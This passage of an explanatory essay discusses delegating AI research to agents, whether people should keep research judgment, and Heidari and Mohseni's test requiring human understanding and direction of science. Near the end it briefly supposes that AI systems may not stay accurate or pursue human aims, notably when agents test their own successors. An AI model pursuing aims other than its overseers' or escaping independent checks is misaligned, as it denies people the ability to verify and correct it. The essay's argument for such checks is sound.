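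Running an analysis is different because it is hard to specify fully in advance, although Zhang classes it as easy to specify and low in tacit knowledge. For example, the instruction "Calculate the rate of harmful answers" is incomplete if a model produces 400 incoherent answers, because it doesn't specify how to count them. To specify the task fully, the researcher would have to anticipate these answers and decide how to count them, which is much of the judgment the task requires.

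She could instead tell the agent to stop whenever it reaches a choice her instructions don't cover. The agent would miss some choices and interrupt her with trivial ones, but she would make some decisions she would otherwise never have heard about.

A laboratory that delegates only specified tasks may also lose some of the agents' best work. In the weak-to-strong project, the agents did worse when people prescribed a sequence of steps. Zhang acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework with users or in controlled experiments, so it is unclear how large that loss would be or how many errors the rule would prevent.

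### Should people preserve the skill at all?

All of these habits take time, and that time would be poorly spent if models soon had better research judgment than people. Anthropic says that people have an advantage in taste "for now", which leaves open the possibility that models will acquire taste too.

There is a strong case for expecting models to overtake people in research judgment. In Anthropic's test of choosing next steps, the best model's score on cases where researchers had taken detours rose by 13 points in about five months. Human judgment is also less reliable than the word "taste" suggests, since experts predicted winning ideas poorly and safety researchers agreed little about proposals. Models can also learn from far more experiments than a person could run. A student who starts training today will need years to develop good judgment, and models may have overtaken her by then.

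Bisht and colleagues doubt that current methods will give models research judgment, at least in the natural sciences. Models learn from published papers, which leave out tacit knowledge and most failures. Training on people's preferences then pushes their answers towards the consensus. When Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses, the answers converged.

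One of Bisht and colleagues' own examples shows that missing knowledge about failures can sometimes be supplied. Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) trained a machine-learning model on chemical syntheses, including unpublished failures. The experiments it selected were more successful than those chosen by experienced chemists. An AI laboratory is well placed to do the same, because its agents' run logs can preserve every failed experiment. Their objection about missing failures is therefore weaker for AI research than for chemistry. Their point about convergence is harder to answer this way, because models trained on the same logs might all learn the same blind spots.

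Chess shows that people can improve at something after machines surpass them. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* reports that top grandmasters, who study with engines, are stronger than any previous generation, even though they can't fully understand some of the engines' moves. But players have a reason to practise because they must choose their own moves in tournaments, and a research director who can always ask an agent doesn't have that reason.

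Heidari and Mohseni argue that people should keep understanding and directing science even if AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient at it. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. People would use its vaccines, but nobody could say why they worked or continue the work if the oracle disappeared. In their view, science exists partly so that people can understand the world and decide together what to do in it.

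They derive a two-part test for delegating a task:

- *Human understanding*: the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so.
- *Human direction*: accountable people must keep the judgments about which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

The requirement of human direction mainly protects strategic judgment. Heidari and Mohseni say that even an AI that knew people's values perfectly should not choose the research agenda, just as a perfect prediction of an election should not replace the vote. That is a reasonable argument about goals, but it is not a reason for a person to read a plot that an AI reads better. The case for keeping tactical judgment has to rest on the requirement of human understanding.

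Heidari and Mohseni's best practical argument for human understanding is that AI that is more accurate than people today may not stay accurate in new areas or pursue human aims. To confirm that it does, people need a check that doesn't depend entirely on the systems they are checking, especially when agents run the experiments that test their own successors. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this argument would be weaker if people could verify independently that AI systems were reliable and shared human aims. They would still value understanding for itself and as a condition of self-government, but a laboratory under pressure is less likely to pay for it for those reasons.

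The most serious objection is that requiring people to understand each step could delay a cure that AI might have found years sooner, and people could die as a result. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors could use a treatment once trials showed that it worked, as they did with general anaesthesia, while scientists labelled it "verified" and kept trying to understand it. In extreme emergencies, they would suspend that requirement for the research itself if the people affected or their representatives openly agreed. They admit that trying to understand known results still takes resources away from finding new ones.

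Another objection is that science loses skills all the time, and few researchers now do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni answer that the old skills usually passed to specialists or toolmakers, whom others could question, whereas an AI can take over a task without leaving anyone who understands it. They ask only that the community as a whole understand everything, not that each researcher does.

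This makes their position less demanding than it first appears. A laboratory could have a few people run experiments by hand and rotate others through the group, while most of its directors worked through agents. Heidari and Mohseni also accept some use of AI. Heidari wrote the thesis and first draft without it, but discloses that she took the wording of the two-part test from Claude's suggestions, with minor changes.
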